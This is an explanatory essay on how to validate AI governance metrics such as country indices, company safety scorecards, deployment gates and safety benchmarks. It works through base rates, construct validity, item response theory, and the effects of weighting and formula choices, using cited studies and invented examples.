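# Validating AI Governance Metrics Against Historical Cases

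## What an AI governance metric is and what it means to validate one

An AI governance metric is a number calculated from facts about a country, a company, an AI model or a deployment (one AI system put to one use, such as a hospital's triage software). The number stands in for a property that nobody can observe directly, called the construct, such as the quality of a company's risk management. The observable facts used to calculate the number are called indicators, such as whether a company has published a safety framework or lets outsiders test its models before release. Some metrics also have a threshold, a value at which some action is required, such as reporting to a regulator or halting the deployment.

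Validating a metric means gathering evidence that it is good enough for its intended use. A rough score may be fine for starting a conversation about which countries lag behind, but far too rough to justify taking a product off the market. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on how researchers test AI agents, makes a similar distinction. It treats weak validity as a scientific problem when academics compare benchmarks, but as a governance failure when the same numbers support deployment decisions, safety certifications or regulatory claims.

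### Four kinds of metric

Country indices score governments. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes one that covers 135 countries with 38 indicators, ranging from laws on children's rights in AI to the affordability of phones. The average country scores about 35 out of 100 (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*). A low score has no automatic consequences; the index is meant to help governments learn from each other and to help civil society hold them to account. It covers whether governance measures exist and what features they have, but Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly assess whether those measures work.

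Company scorecards do the same for AI developers. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts read evidence on nine companies, organized under 37 indicators in six domains, and gave each company letter grades by domain. The experts could weigh the indicators within a domain however they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3) and Mistral last with an F (0.33). The institute hopes the index will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards."

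Other scorecards measure narrower constructs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates only the safety frameworks of 12 companies and finds a median of 18%, while Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* rates 13 companies on disclosure and finds a mean of 41. Because these scores measure different things, they don't show that the second group is twice as safe as the first.

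A go or no-go gate determines whether a single deployment goes live. *Paper 4 · Historical replay* (2026), an online research project, uses five gates: safety, bias, calibration, traceability and depth of evidence. A deployment that fails any one of them is rejected, however well it does on the rest.

Legal triggers impose duties based on a number. The simplest use one measurable quantity, such as training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act has a training compute threshold. Others use a score from a long questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is mandatory for federal departments that automate administrative decisions. It has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, and the percentage score places a project in one of four impact levels, with cut-offs at 25%, 50% and 75%. Higher levels carry heavier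 duties, such as stricter peer review and more human involvement in decisions.

The Canadian tool also shows that a single scoring rule can change a project's impact level. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points gets 15% taken off its risk score, while one that falls a point short gets no deduction. A project with 90 risk points scores 53%, which puts it at Level III, "high impact". The deduction lowers it to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II.

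### A small index, worked through

Most of these metrics are composite indices, which combine several scaled and weighted indicators into one score. In each of the Global Index's five subject areas, government AI policy counts for 60% of the score, the engagement of civil society organisations for 10%, and enabling conditions such as rule of law and cybersecurity for 30%. Each of these parts is itself an average of indicators, but the following example treats each as a single indicator scored from 0 to 100. A hypothetical development bank funds AI projects only in countries that score 60 or more. The bank's threshold and the two countries in this example are also invented.

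| Indicator | Weight | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy | 0.6 | 70 | 90 |
| Civil society engagement | 0.1 | 60 | 10 |
| Enabling conditions | 0.3 | 50 | 20 |
| Score | | 63 | 61 |

Country A's score is 0.6 × 70 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 63. Country B has impressive laws, almost no civil society involvement and weak institutions, but it still gets its funding. This is compensatory scoring, in which a high value on one indicator makes up for a low value on another. If the bank instead used a non-compensatory rule, such as requiring at least 40 on every indicator, Country B would fail and Country A would pass.

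The real index reduces the problem by penalizing governments that use AI in ways it classes as an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. The penalty is 4% for one documented case and rises to 10% for four or more. Two cases would lower Country A's score by 7%, to 58.6, and it would get no money from the bank.

The choice between the two kinds of scoring can also change verdicts on real cases. *Paper 4 · Historical replay* compares its gates with a compensatory score that uses the same evidence and a pass mark of 0.50. The two methods agree on ten of twelve well-known failures. The other two, Google's flu forecaster (0.57) and Uber's self-driving car (0.51), would have passed on the compensatory score but failed the gates.

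### Flags, failures and the base rate

Once a metric has a threshold, it sorts cases into flagged and unflagged. The cases themselves either fail or don't. That gives a table with four cells, and nearly everything about validation comes back to it. Here it is with the project's headline numbers, from twelve documented failures and twelve medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, which served as the non-failures:

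| | Failed | Did not fail |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 11 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 12 |

Sensitivity is the share of failures that the metric flags, here 11/12, or 92%. Specificity is the share of non-failures that it does not flag, here 12/12, or 100%. Both are very good, but twelve is a small sample. A metric with a 10% false-alarm rate would clear all twelve harmless devices about 28% of the time (0.9^12).

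A regulator will usually care about a third quantity, the share of flagged deployments that would really have failed. In the table it is 11 out of 11. But that share depends on the mix of cases, and the researchers chose half failures and half non-failures. The share of all deployments that fail, the base rate, is probably far lower.

The arithmetic is short. Call the base rate p, the sensitivity s and the specificity c. Out of N deployments, pN fail, and the metric flags s × pN of them. The other (1 − p)N do not fail, and the metric wrongly flags (1 − c) × (1 − p)N of those. So the share of flags that are correct is

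sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)).

Take a metric with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and apply it to 10,000 deployments:

| Base rate | Failures | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 999 | 1% |

The metric is equally accurate in every row. Only the failure rate changes, and as failure becomes rarer, the share of the metric's failure predictions that are correct falls from 90% to about 1%.

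At a base rate of 1%, there are eleven false alarms for every correct flag. How much that matters depends on what a flag leads to. The metric could still be worth using if a flag means that an official spends an afternoon reading documents, but if it means suspension, the regulator halts 990 harmless deployments to stop 90 bad ones. For even half the flags to be correct at the same base rate and sensitivity, specificity would have to reach about 99.1%. To show that with 95% confidence, a validator would need around 330 non-failures without a single false alarm, far more than the twelve controls.

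Nobody knows the base rate of failure for AI deployments with much confidence. The obvious source is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), which analyses 480 incidents, warns that the database probably underrepresents problems that organisations catch and fix before the public hears of them. Only 24 of the 480 were detected internally. The database also doesn't count the deployments that went fine, so even with better incident reporting it couldn't be used on its own to calculate a failure rate.

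### Retrospective and forward tests

Evaluators can fill in the four cells with a retrospective test or a forward test. In a retrospective test, they apply the metric to past cases whose outcomes are already known. In a forward test, they fix the scores and the method first, then compare the scores with what happens.

Retrospective tests are popular because they are inexpensive and quick, and because, if serious failures are rare, most of those available to study are in the past. But everyone involved knows how each case ended, and this can influence which cases they pick, what they count as evidence and how they judge borderline indicators. A forward test avoids this problem because nobody knows the outcomes yet, but it may take years before there are enough failures to draw a conclusion.

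A perfect retrospective result can therefore mean less than it seems to. On a larger set of 61 failures and 30 non-failures, the gates in *Paper 4 · Historical replay* made no mistakes. The project seems right to attribute this to how it encoded the cases and to the logic of the gates, and to say that it is not prospective validation.

*EmbodiedGovBench* (2026) also acknowledges the limits of its governance score for AI agents that control robots. In simulation, the score separates four systems known to differ in design. A link between high scores and better behaviour after deployment remains "undemonstrated", and testing for one would take long-running studies that compare the rankings with later incident rates, audit findings and compliance records. Until then, the paper advises against using the score to predict readiness for deployment.

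### The usual pattern of proof

Many proposals take a simpler approach. They list some notorious failures, show that the metric would have caught them, and attach consequences to the score. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, November 2025), for example, lays out every step. It proposes an Incident Severity Score to help protect democratic institutions from harm by language models.

The basic version has four inputs, each between 0 and 1: the size of the democratic harm (impact), the ease of malicious use (exploitability), the potential to spread (replicability) and the number of people exposed (exposure). Stakeholders choose weights that add up to 1, and the score is the weighted average of the inputs. A second formula is meant for risks that reinforce each other. It subtracts each input from 1, raises the result to the power of that input's weight, multiplies the four results together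 and subtracts the product from 1.

The choice of formula can change the score considerably. Suppose a campaign chatbot gets 0.9 for impact, 0.3 for exploitability, 0.3 for replicability and 0.7 for exposure, with equal weights. The average is 0.55, while the second formula gives 0.65. A more elaborate version of the score covers seven categories of democratic risk, including surveillance and electoral manipulation, and uses past incidents to estimate a weight for each category and each pair of categories.

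The gap between 0.55 and 0.65 matters because enforcement starts at 0.6. Above that value, a committee may demand an impact assessment with 15 to 30 days of consultation, order design changes or impose monitoring. Above 0.8, in extreme cases, it may suspend the deployment. Assessment would become mandatory two to four years into the plan for automated political advertising, synthetic news and chatbots that target voters. Sahoo and Chhawacharia intend high scores to start a deliberation rather than an automatic response, and the committee keeps its discretion.

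The thresholds are less settled than they look, though. Another appendix of the same paper sets the level for an emergency response at 0.75 once the system matures. It also says interventions start when a large enough share of scores exceeds the level, with that share calculated from historical incidents. Read literally, that rule doesn't depend on the deployment under review, so at any given moment it would trigger interventions for every deployment or for none.

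Sahoo and Chhawacharia plan to validate the framework on three historical cases but have not yet done so. The cases are Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used data harvested from Facebook users in political campaigns; China's social credit systems; and failures of content moderation during the 2020 elections. For each case, they will reconstruct the inputs from evidence of the time, compute the score under different stakeholder weights, check whether it would have crossed a threshold, and compare the framework's advice with what happened. They will also use these cases to calibrate the thresholds, so the thresholds will be tested on the same cases used to set them.

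Using evidence from the time and trying several sets of weights are both good rules. But all three cases are failures, so they can fill only the left-hand column of the four-cell table. The exercise can therefore measure a metric's sensitivity but not its specificity, and a metric that gave 0.9 to every AI system would get a perfect score.

The cases are also an odd choice for testing the score. Cambridge Analytica became a scandal in 2018, years before chatbots were in wide use, and China's systems are a strange test because the paper says authoritarian states should not adopt the framework. These mismatches don't show that the score is bad, but they do mean that catching all three cases would be very weak evidence that it is good.

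Larger projects have the same gap. In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) developed a composite risk score from more than 1,200 recorded incidents, a far broader base than three scandals, and suggest using it in model audits and conformity checks. But nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from incidents alone, however many there are, because that also requires records of uneventful deployments.

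Someone who has to validate a metric, or to judge whether another person has done so, needs answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

1. What construct should the score measure, and does the evidence support reading it that way?
2. Would other reasonable weights, formulas or scorers give much the same results?
3. Who chose the past cases, and did the scorers use only what people could have known at the time?
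4. How much worse does the metric do on cases that played no part in building it?
5. What counts as a failure, and who records it?
6. Do scores fixed in advance go with what happens later?
7. Why does the threshold sit where it does, and what do mistakes on either side of it cost?
8. Does the metric still work once people know that the threshold binds them?
9. How much of this evidence does the intended use require, given that a published ranking can do far less damage than a ban?

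## Saying what the score measures and testing whether it does

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. A validator builds the case for it in steps, not with a single statistic, and the later steps depend on the earlier ones.

The first step is to define the construct. The second is to check whether the indicators cover all of it, which psychologists call content validity. The third is to compare the score with other measures. It should agree with measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and should not follow measures of something else too closely (discriminant validity). Last, the score should have some link to outcomes in the world, such as accidents or enforcement actions. *Measurement Without Validity* calls this link criterion validity. A forward test examines the version called predictive validity.

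### Defining the construct

The Global Index on Responsible AI is about designing, using and governing AI in ways that respect human rights, protect people and serve the public. But Adeleke and colleagues score only whether governance measures exist and what features they have, not their effects.

A country can earn up to 22 points on each of the 17 AI policy indicators. Up to 12 of them depend on the type of document the government has issued and whether it is binding. Another 6 are for government initiatives, at 2 points each. Provisions for carrying the policy out (a responsible body, a plan, a budget, monitoring) are worth at most 1 point altogether. So a document of the highest-scoring type can earn more than half the points even if nobody enforces it.

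The index openly counts laws and strategies, which is a reasonable thing to measure. Problems arise when someone uses the score to measure something else. The hypothetical development bank with a threshold of 60 presumably wants to know whether AI projects will be well run, and the score is only indirect evidence of that.

The AI Pluralism Index has a similar gap. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) defines AI pluralism as the degree to which the people affected by AI can shape its objectives, data practices, safeguards and deployment. The index weights participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability equally when rating AI producers, but it credits only practices that leave a public record. A public consultation counts if the company publishes what it did with the responses, while a private advisory group doesn't count, however much influence it has. This makes the scores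 easy for outsiders to check, but they partly measure how much a company publishes.

Mushkani deals with this by calculating three scores. One averages only the indicators with evidence, one counts every unknown indicator as 0, and one counts every unknown as 1. In the pilot, OpenAI scored 0.32 on the indicators with evidence, which were about 40% of the total. Anthropic scored 0.20 with about 28%. If we assume coverage is the same in all four areas, OpenAI's lowest possible score is 0.32 × 0.40 = 0.13 and its highest is 0.13 + 0.60 = 0.73. Anthropic's range is 0.06 to 0.78, which contains all of OpenAI's. We therefore can't tell from the pilot which company is more pluralistic, even though OpenAI's headline score is higher.

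### Checking what the indicators cover

A content check needs a list of the construct's parts, preferably one that someone else wrote. Adeleke and colleagues matched their indicators to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. All ten of the Recommendation's principles and nine of its eleven policy areas have at least one indicator. The two policy areas without any are health and social well-being, and development and international cooperation. A ministry would therefore need other indicators to compare how countries govern AI in hospitals.

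An indicator in every row doesn't guarantee good coverage. The index has only one indicator, access to public information, for the policy area of ethical governance and stewardship, which is about building inclusive and transparent governance.

Safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI models, have larger gaps. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the model capabilities listed under the EU AI Act. About 62% of the relevant coverage concerned hallucination and 31% concerned reliable performance. No question tested for evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only for risks their designers had specified beforehand. Only 34% state which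 risks they leave out.

An index can also include indicators that don't measure what its score is meant to measure. The Future of Life Institute's company index has ten indicators for information sharing, including whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Answering a survey is at least a form of openness, but endorsing the statement means taking a position on policy, and two companies with identical safety practices could easily differ on that. Since the reviewers choose their own weights, outsiders can't work out how much the endorsement affected the grades.

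### Agreement with some measures and separation from others

Mushkani states in advance which correlations to expect. Transparency scores are expected to correlate with outside measures of transparency, though not perfectly, and inclusivity scores with independent measures of language coverage and accessibility. Accountability scores are expected to be higher for companies that have audits and programmes for disclosing security flaws. More designers of indices should make such predictions, because without them a researcher can explain almost any correlation after seeing it.

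The predictions are too vague to fail because they don't specify how large the correlations should be. A correlation of either 0.2 or 0.9 with another transparency index would fit. The pilot also has only 12 producers, and with so few, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. The pilot results include scores and coverage but no correlations, so the predictions haven't been tested yet. A firmer prediction might require a correlation of at least 0.6 with an outside transparency index and a clearly lower one with a measure of something else, such as company size.

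A statistical audit of the Global Index examined the correlations between its components. No two components were correlated closely enough to be redundant, and only two pairs fell below the suggested minimum of 0.30. The lowest correlation was 0.14, between rule of law and the share of electricity from low-carbon sources. These correlations can help identify indicators that don't fit, but they can't establish what the index measures, because the components of a misnamed index can also correlate with each other. A good discriminant test would compare the index with national income, because affordable phones, strong cybersecurity and the rule of law are probably all more common in rich countries, whatever those countries do about AI.

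Safety benchmarks may already have a problem of this kind. Richard Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on many of them correlate strongly with general capability. If so, a developer could improve its safety score just by building a more capable model.

### When company ratings disagree

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. Overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, another public scorecard, also gives DeepMind 20% but gives Meta only 5%.

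The Future of Life Institute also puts DeepMind ahead. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected public documents and other evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine returned. Its seven reviewers then graded each company against absolute standards rather than on a curve. Five companies appear in both its index and SaferAI's study:

| Company | SaferAI, overall | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks only |
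|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | C |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | D |

The two orderings agree on nine of the ten possible pairs of companies. A random ordering of the five companies would agree at least this well only about 4% of the time. This is some convergent evidence, although even an imprecise measure could separate Anthropic from xAI.

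SaferAI argues that the ratings disagree about Meta and DeepMind because they measure different things. Its own score covers only what a framework commits the company to do, while the others also count factors such as safety research and model cards (documents that developers publish about a model's tests and limits). Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring after deployment. DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which SaferAI gives less credit.

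Two ratings may disagree because they measure different things, but that explanation could excuse any disagreement, so it needs a test. A natural test is to compare the ratings only where they grade the same documents for the same property. If the raters were measuring different constructs, the gap should shrink. If it stays the same, at least one rater has probably made an error, or the criteria are too vague to apply consistently.

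This is possible because the Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks separately, under four headings with the same names as SaferAI's: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. DeepMind leads Meta by 0.69 points on the overall index, but by only one grade step (C against C-), or about 0.3 points, on frameworks alone. The gap shrinks by more than half, as it should if SaferAI's explanation is right.

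The ranking doesn't reverse, but SaferAI's gap in the other direction is tiny, with Meta ahead by about 0.75 percentage points on the average of the four dimension scores. Raising DeepMind from 25% to 50% on one criterion of average weight would add about 0.4 points (25 ÷ 65), so two such changes would erase Meta's lead. SaferAI says reasonable evaluators might disagree over this sort of boundary. I would read the two companies as tied on their written frameworks, with DeepMind ahead on the broader construct.

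Some frameworks changed between the two assessments, which complicates the comparison a little. Anthropic, for example, replaced the policy that SaferAI had scored. But the later changes didn't create the disagreement about Meta and DeepMind, because the Future of Life Institute had already scored DeepMind at 1.76 and Meta at 1.06 in July 2025.

If one rater gave a company 75% for appointing an executive risk officer and another gave it zero, based on the same page of the same document, that would be a real error, because a difference in what the raters meant to measure could not explain it. Ratings of corporate governance also tend to agree poorly, and there too the raters may mean different things or may just be unreliable.

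Even a perfectly reliable framework score would leave many questions unanswered. SaferAI's criteria cover whether a company has made commitments, not how good they are, so a company can score well by defining a danger threshold, even one that is far too high. A company can also ignore its commitments. SaferAI notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%, and this raises a question about independence. SaferAI disclosed its role, but G42 isn't in the Future of Life Institute's index, so the comparison above can't be used to check that score.

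### Looking inside a safety benchmark

Company indices inherit the problems of the tests they use. The Future of Life Institute, for example, uses HELM Safety, a set of benchmarks that Stanford runs on many models, as one of its indicators of current harms. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether part of HELM Safety measures a single property, the tendency to refuse harmful requests.

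Four of the datasets in HELM Safety could plausibly measure this. On three, nearly every model passed nearly every item, so scores barely differed between models. That left HarmBench, which had an average pass rate of 67%. Stewart and colleagues analysed the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

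Their main tool was item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model passes an item is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates models with different tendencies. If HarmBench measures one thing, a single θ for each model should predict that model's results well. If it measures several, predictions should improve when each model has a separate θ for each type of item.

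The researchers fitted both versions to 80% of the responses and predicted the other 20%, repeating this with five different splits. They measured error by log-loss, where lower is better. The best single-θ version, which had an extra parameter for each item, scored 0.322. The version with separate tendencies for direct, contextual and copyright items scored 0.258 and had the lower error in all five splits. These scores mean that the typical predicted probability of the actual outcome rose from about 72% to 77%.

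Copyright correlated less strongly with the other two tendencies (0.45 and 0.60) than they did with each other (0.79). This makes sense, since reproducing a protected text depends largely on whether the model memorised it. But copyright doesn't fully explain why one tendency wasn't enough, because two still predicted better than one after the researchers removed the copyright items.

An invented example shows why it matters:

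| Items passed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests (199) | 180 | 120 |
| Contextual requests (99) | 80 | 55 |
| Copyright (100) | 10 | 95 |
| Total (398) | 270 | 270 |

Both models score 68%, but Model A fails on 19 of the direct harmful requests and Model B fails on 79. A regulator worried about weapons or cybercrime would very much want to know about this difference, and the score doesn't show it.

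Stewart and colleagues also tested for items that favour one developer. They compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall refusal scores and found 13 items on which the two groups differed. When they matched the models separately on each type of item, only 1 remained. This suggests that the overall score mixed different abilities, but the sample had just 21 OpenAI models and 11 from Anthropic, and matching on narrower scores can also hide real differences between developers, as the researchers point out.

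A correlation of 0.79 is high, and the total may still be fine for separating very careful models from careless ones, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two models with similar scores.

### Swapping the questions and the scorers

A benchmark consists of a set of prompts and a method of scoring the answers, usually with another AI model as the judge. Designers could combine the prompts from one benchmark with the scoring method from another. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested all 25 combinations of prompts and scorers from five harm benchmarks on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer, so any difference between their scores came from the scoring.

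The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark rated 97% of answers unsafe with its own scorer, but the rate for the same prompts was about 12% with the scorer from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. The first scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the second looks for specific harmful details. Both are possible meanings of "unsafe", but a law requiring an unsafe rate below 20% would set a very different standard depending on the scorer.

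Overall, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompts. This pattern held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive. Rankings were steady at the safe and unsafe ends but not in the middle, where one model adapted for finance moved across nine rank positions.

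The study also directly tests convergent and discriminant validity, based on a method the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. For each type of harm, the researchers ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated how well the rankings agreed across benchmarks. They then calculated how well that harm's ranking agreed with those for other harms on the same benchmark. If the benchmarks really measure privacy harm, two privacy rankings from different benchmarks should agree more than a privacy ranking and a fraud ranking from the same one.

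| Type of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only four of the ten types of harm passed, three of them by less than 0.01, which is effectively a tie with 13 models. The failure on privacy is much harder to attribute to chance. The researchers matched categories by their labels, so the cause may be that the benchmarks use the same word for different things. The high correlations in both columns also need some caution, because three of the models were versions with their tendency to refuse deliberately removed. Models that comply with almost everything will score as unsafe on any benchmark and for any harm, which raises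 all the correlations.

Yu and colleagues found that only 79 of their 210 benchmarks (38%) ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard. Grounding gives other people something to check a definition against, but it doesn't guarantee that benchmarks will be consistent. All five benchmarks in the crossed study took their categories from AI companies' usage policies, and they still differed on privacy.

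### From test results to outcomes

A benchmark can pass all these checks and still be a poor indicator of harm. Yu and colleagues describe a chain of proxies in which designers use a set of prompts to represent safety, then a number to represent the answers. Harm may therefore not fall in proportion to the score.

They suggest one partial repair, which is to multiply a model's failure rate by how often people really make that kind of request. In their data for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, the failure rate was 2.2% for self-harm prompts and 19.4% for violence and extremism. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of a sample of real conversations, and violence and extremism 0.79%. By their formula, the expected rates of bad answers are about 1 in 90,000 conversations and 1 in 650. A ninefold difference on the benchmark becomes one of about 140 times. (The paper gives a figure for violence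 of about 1 in 90, which must be a slip, because it is higher than the share of all conversations on that subject.)

The result estimates exposure, which is closer to harm than a refusal rate is. But it leaves out how serious each bad answer would be, and nobody has observed the harm itself.

### Faults in the audits

Validity audits are measurements too, and they can have errors that don't show in the final figures. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the faults in their own audit of five benchmarks on two models.

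In the audit, researchers made small edits to test items. Some changed only the format or wording, which shouldn't affect the results, and others changed what the benchmark is meant to measure. The researchers divided the average effect of the second kind by the larger of the format and wording effects, or by 0.01 if both were smaller. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the benchmark responds to what it is meant to measure.

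One format edit never reached the models on two of the benchmarks. The team had updated an older part of the code but not the scoring code, so the "edited" prompts were identical to the originals. Later, while repairing the audit, they introduced another bug that made the measured effects of format and wording exactly zero. If the true effects of both kinds of edit are 0.05, the correct ratio is 1, which is no evidence of validity. With the bug, the ratio becomes 0.05 / 0.01 = 5, which looks excellent.

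One of the benchmarks, BBQ, tests for social bias, and a fair model should answer the same way when the social group in a question changes. Even if the code had been correct, a low ratio on BBQ could have meant either that the benchmark was broken or that the model was fair.

Li and colleagues confirmed none of their ten combinations of model and benchmark, and could not have, because two of the six checks they required were still only proposals. Their study is good evidence that such faults occur, but it doesn't show how common they are. A simple precaution is to try an audit first on a case with a known answer. For example, if a set of edits should change every response and the audit measures no effect, the fault is in the audit.

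## Checking the weights, the formula and the scorers

Two people can rank the same countries differently from the same facts, because anyone building a composite index has to choose how to put the indicators on a common scale, weight them, combine them and handle missing evidence. The standard guide to these choices is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written jointly with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

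### Scaling

An index can't average a number of audits with a percentage, so its builder first converts both to a common scale. This is called normalisation. The min-max method subtracts the lowest value in the sample and divides by the range:

(x − min) / (max − min).

Suppose three AI developers let 2, 4 and 6 outside teams test their models. They score 0, 0.5 and 1. Then a fourth developer, with 22 teams, joins the index. The first three now score 0, 0.1 and 0.2, although none of them has changed anything. The gaps between their scores are a fifth of their old size, so this indicator now separates them much less.

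Ranks resist outliers like the fourth developer, but they don't show how large the differences are. Fixed bounds avoid both problems if there is a natural minimum and maximum. The Global Index on Responsible AI uses fixed bounds of 0 and 22 points for its AI policy indicators. For its 15 indicators from outside sources, such as rule of law, it uses the lowest and highest values among the countries, so a country can lose points because the leader improved.

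### Weighting

The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them. For example, *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a report on laws against misinformation, has an index of state powers that gives 1 point for coverage, 1 for correction orders, 2 for content removal, 3 for fines and 5 for imprisonment. A country with only imprisonment would score 5, and one with the first three powers would score 4. If each power counted equally, the scores would be 1 and 3. Data can't settle whether prison is five times as severe as a correction order. The report's regional findings held when it used equal weights, but it warns that individual jurisdictions' scores may still depend on the weights.

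Equal weighting is also a choice, and there is often more than one way to do it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on eight commitments, split into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Google gets 77% and Microsoft 73% if each indicator has equal weight, but Google gets 72% and Microsoft 74% if each commitment does. One reason the order changes is that the commitment on reporting by third parties has only two indicators. Microsoft met both and Google met one, a difference of 3.3 points in the overall score by the first method and 6.25 by the second.

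Similarly, a policy indicator's weight in the Global Index depends on how many others share its subject area. AI literacy is one of three in its area, so it makes up 4% of the total score (0.6 × 1/5 × 1/3). Access to redress is one of four and makes up 3%. AI literacy therefore counts a third more than redress, which was probably not intended.

The index's main weights (60% for policy, 10% for civil society and 30% for enabling conditions) were chosen more deliberately. They come from an exercise for the first edition in which members of the core team each divided 100 points among the parts. Adeleke and colleagues give civil society a low weight partly because data on it are harder to compare across countries. That is understandable, but the OECD handbook warns that weighting by data quality can favour whatever is easiest to measure.

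### Combining

The choice of formula determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Suppose system A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on three equally weighted indicators, while system B scores 0.6 on all three:

| Formula | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.67 | 0.60 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.60 | B |

The arithmetic mean adds the three scores and divides by three. It is fully compensatory, since a gain of 0.1 in one score cancels a loss of 0.1 in another. The geometric mean is the cube root of the scores' product, and it is lower for uneven scores than for even scores with the same sum. The minimum is non-compensatory, because only the lowest score counts.

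The effect of the weights also depends on the formula. If the first two indicators share the remaining weight equally, A ranks first on the arithmetic mean until the third indicator's weight reaches about 43%, but on the geometric mean only until it reaches about 27%. Between those values, a range that includes equal weighting, whether A ranks first depends on which mean is used.

The formulas also give developers different incentives. If A raises its weak score from 0.2 to 0.3, its geometric mean rises by 0.08, but raising a strong score from 0.9 to 1.0 adds only 0.02. Either improvement raises the arithmetic mean by 0.03.

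Whether to use the minimum or the average depends on what the indicators measure. If the third one is whether staff can switch the system off, excellent paperwork shouldn't make up for a 0.2, and the minimum makes sense. If all three are rough measures of the same thing, the 0.2 may just be a scoring error, and the average is safer because a single mistake can't decide the result. Whether Google's flu forecaster and Uber's self-driving car passed depended on the formula.

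### Missing evidence

The OECD handbook describes three ways to deal with missing data: drop the incomplete cases, fill each gap with one estimate, or fill it with several estimates to show the uncertainty. Most methods of filling gaps assume that missing values don't differ systematically from known values in similar cases. That is a poor assumption for AI companies, because a company with weak security has a good reason to publish nothing about it.

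Wang and colleagues gave a company 0 on any indicator for which they found no adequate public evidence. This measures disclosure fairly but may underrate the company's conduct. When an indicator didn't apply, the company often got the point. Many companies earned full marks for watermarking audio and images because they made no models that produce either. Suppose a company has 13 of 30 points, or 43%, and got four of them this way. If the scorers dropped those four indicators, it would have 9 of 26, or 35%.

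The Global Index fills gaps in its data mainly with averages from countries in the same region and income group. Palestine had no data for 8 of the 15 outside indicators. When the index's auditors replaced the estimates with zeros, Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda each moved by ten or more places. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that these two countries' results may reflect how the gaps were filled rather than actual policy conditions.

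### Sensitivity analysis

A builder can test how much these choices matter by varying them, recalculating the index and reporting the range of ranks for each country or company. *EmbodiedGovBench* uses 22 uncalibrated weights in its governance score, and recommends trying at least three sets of weights and flagging any reversal in the order. That is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't test the scaling or the formula.

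The OECD handbook goes further. It tests the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index on 23 countries by drawing the scaling method, formula, weights and omitted indicator at random, over and over. It then calculates how much of the variation in a country's rank comes from each choice:

S = V(E(rank | choice)) / V(rank).

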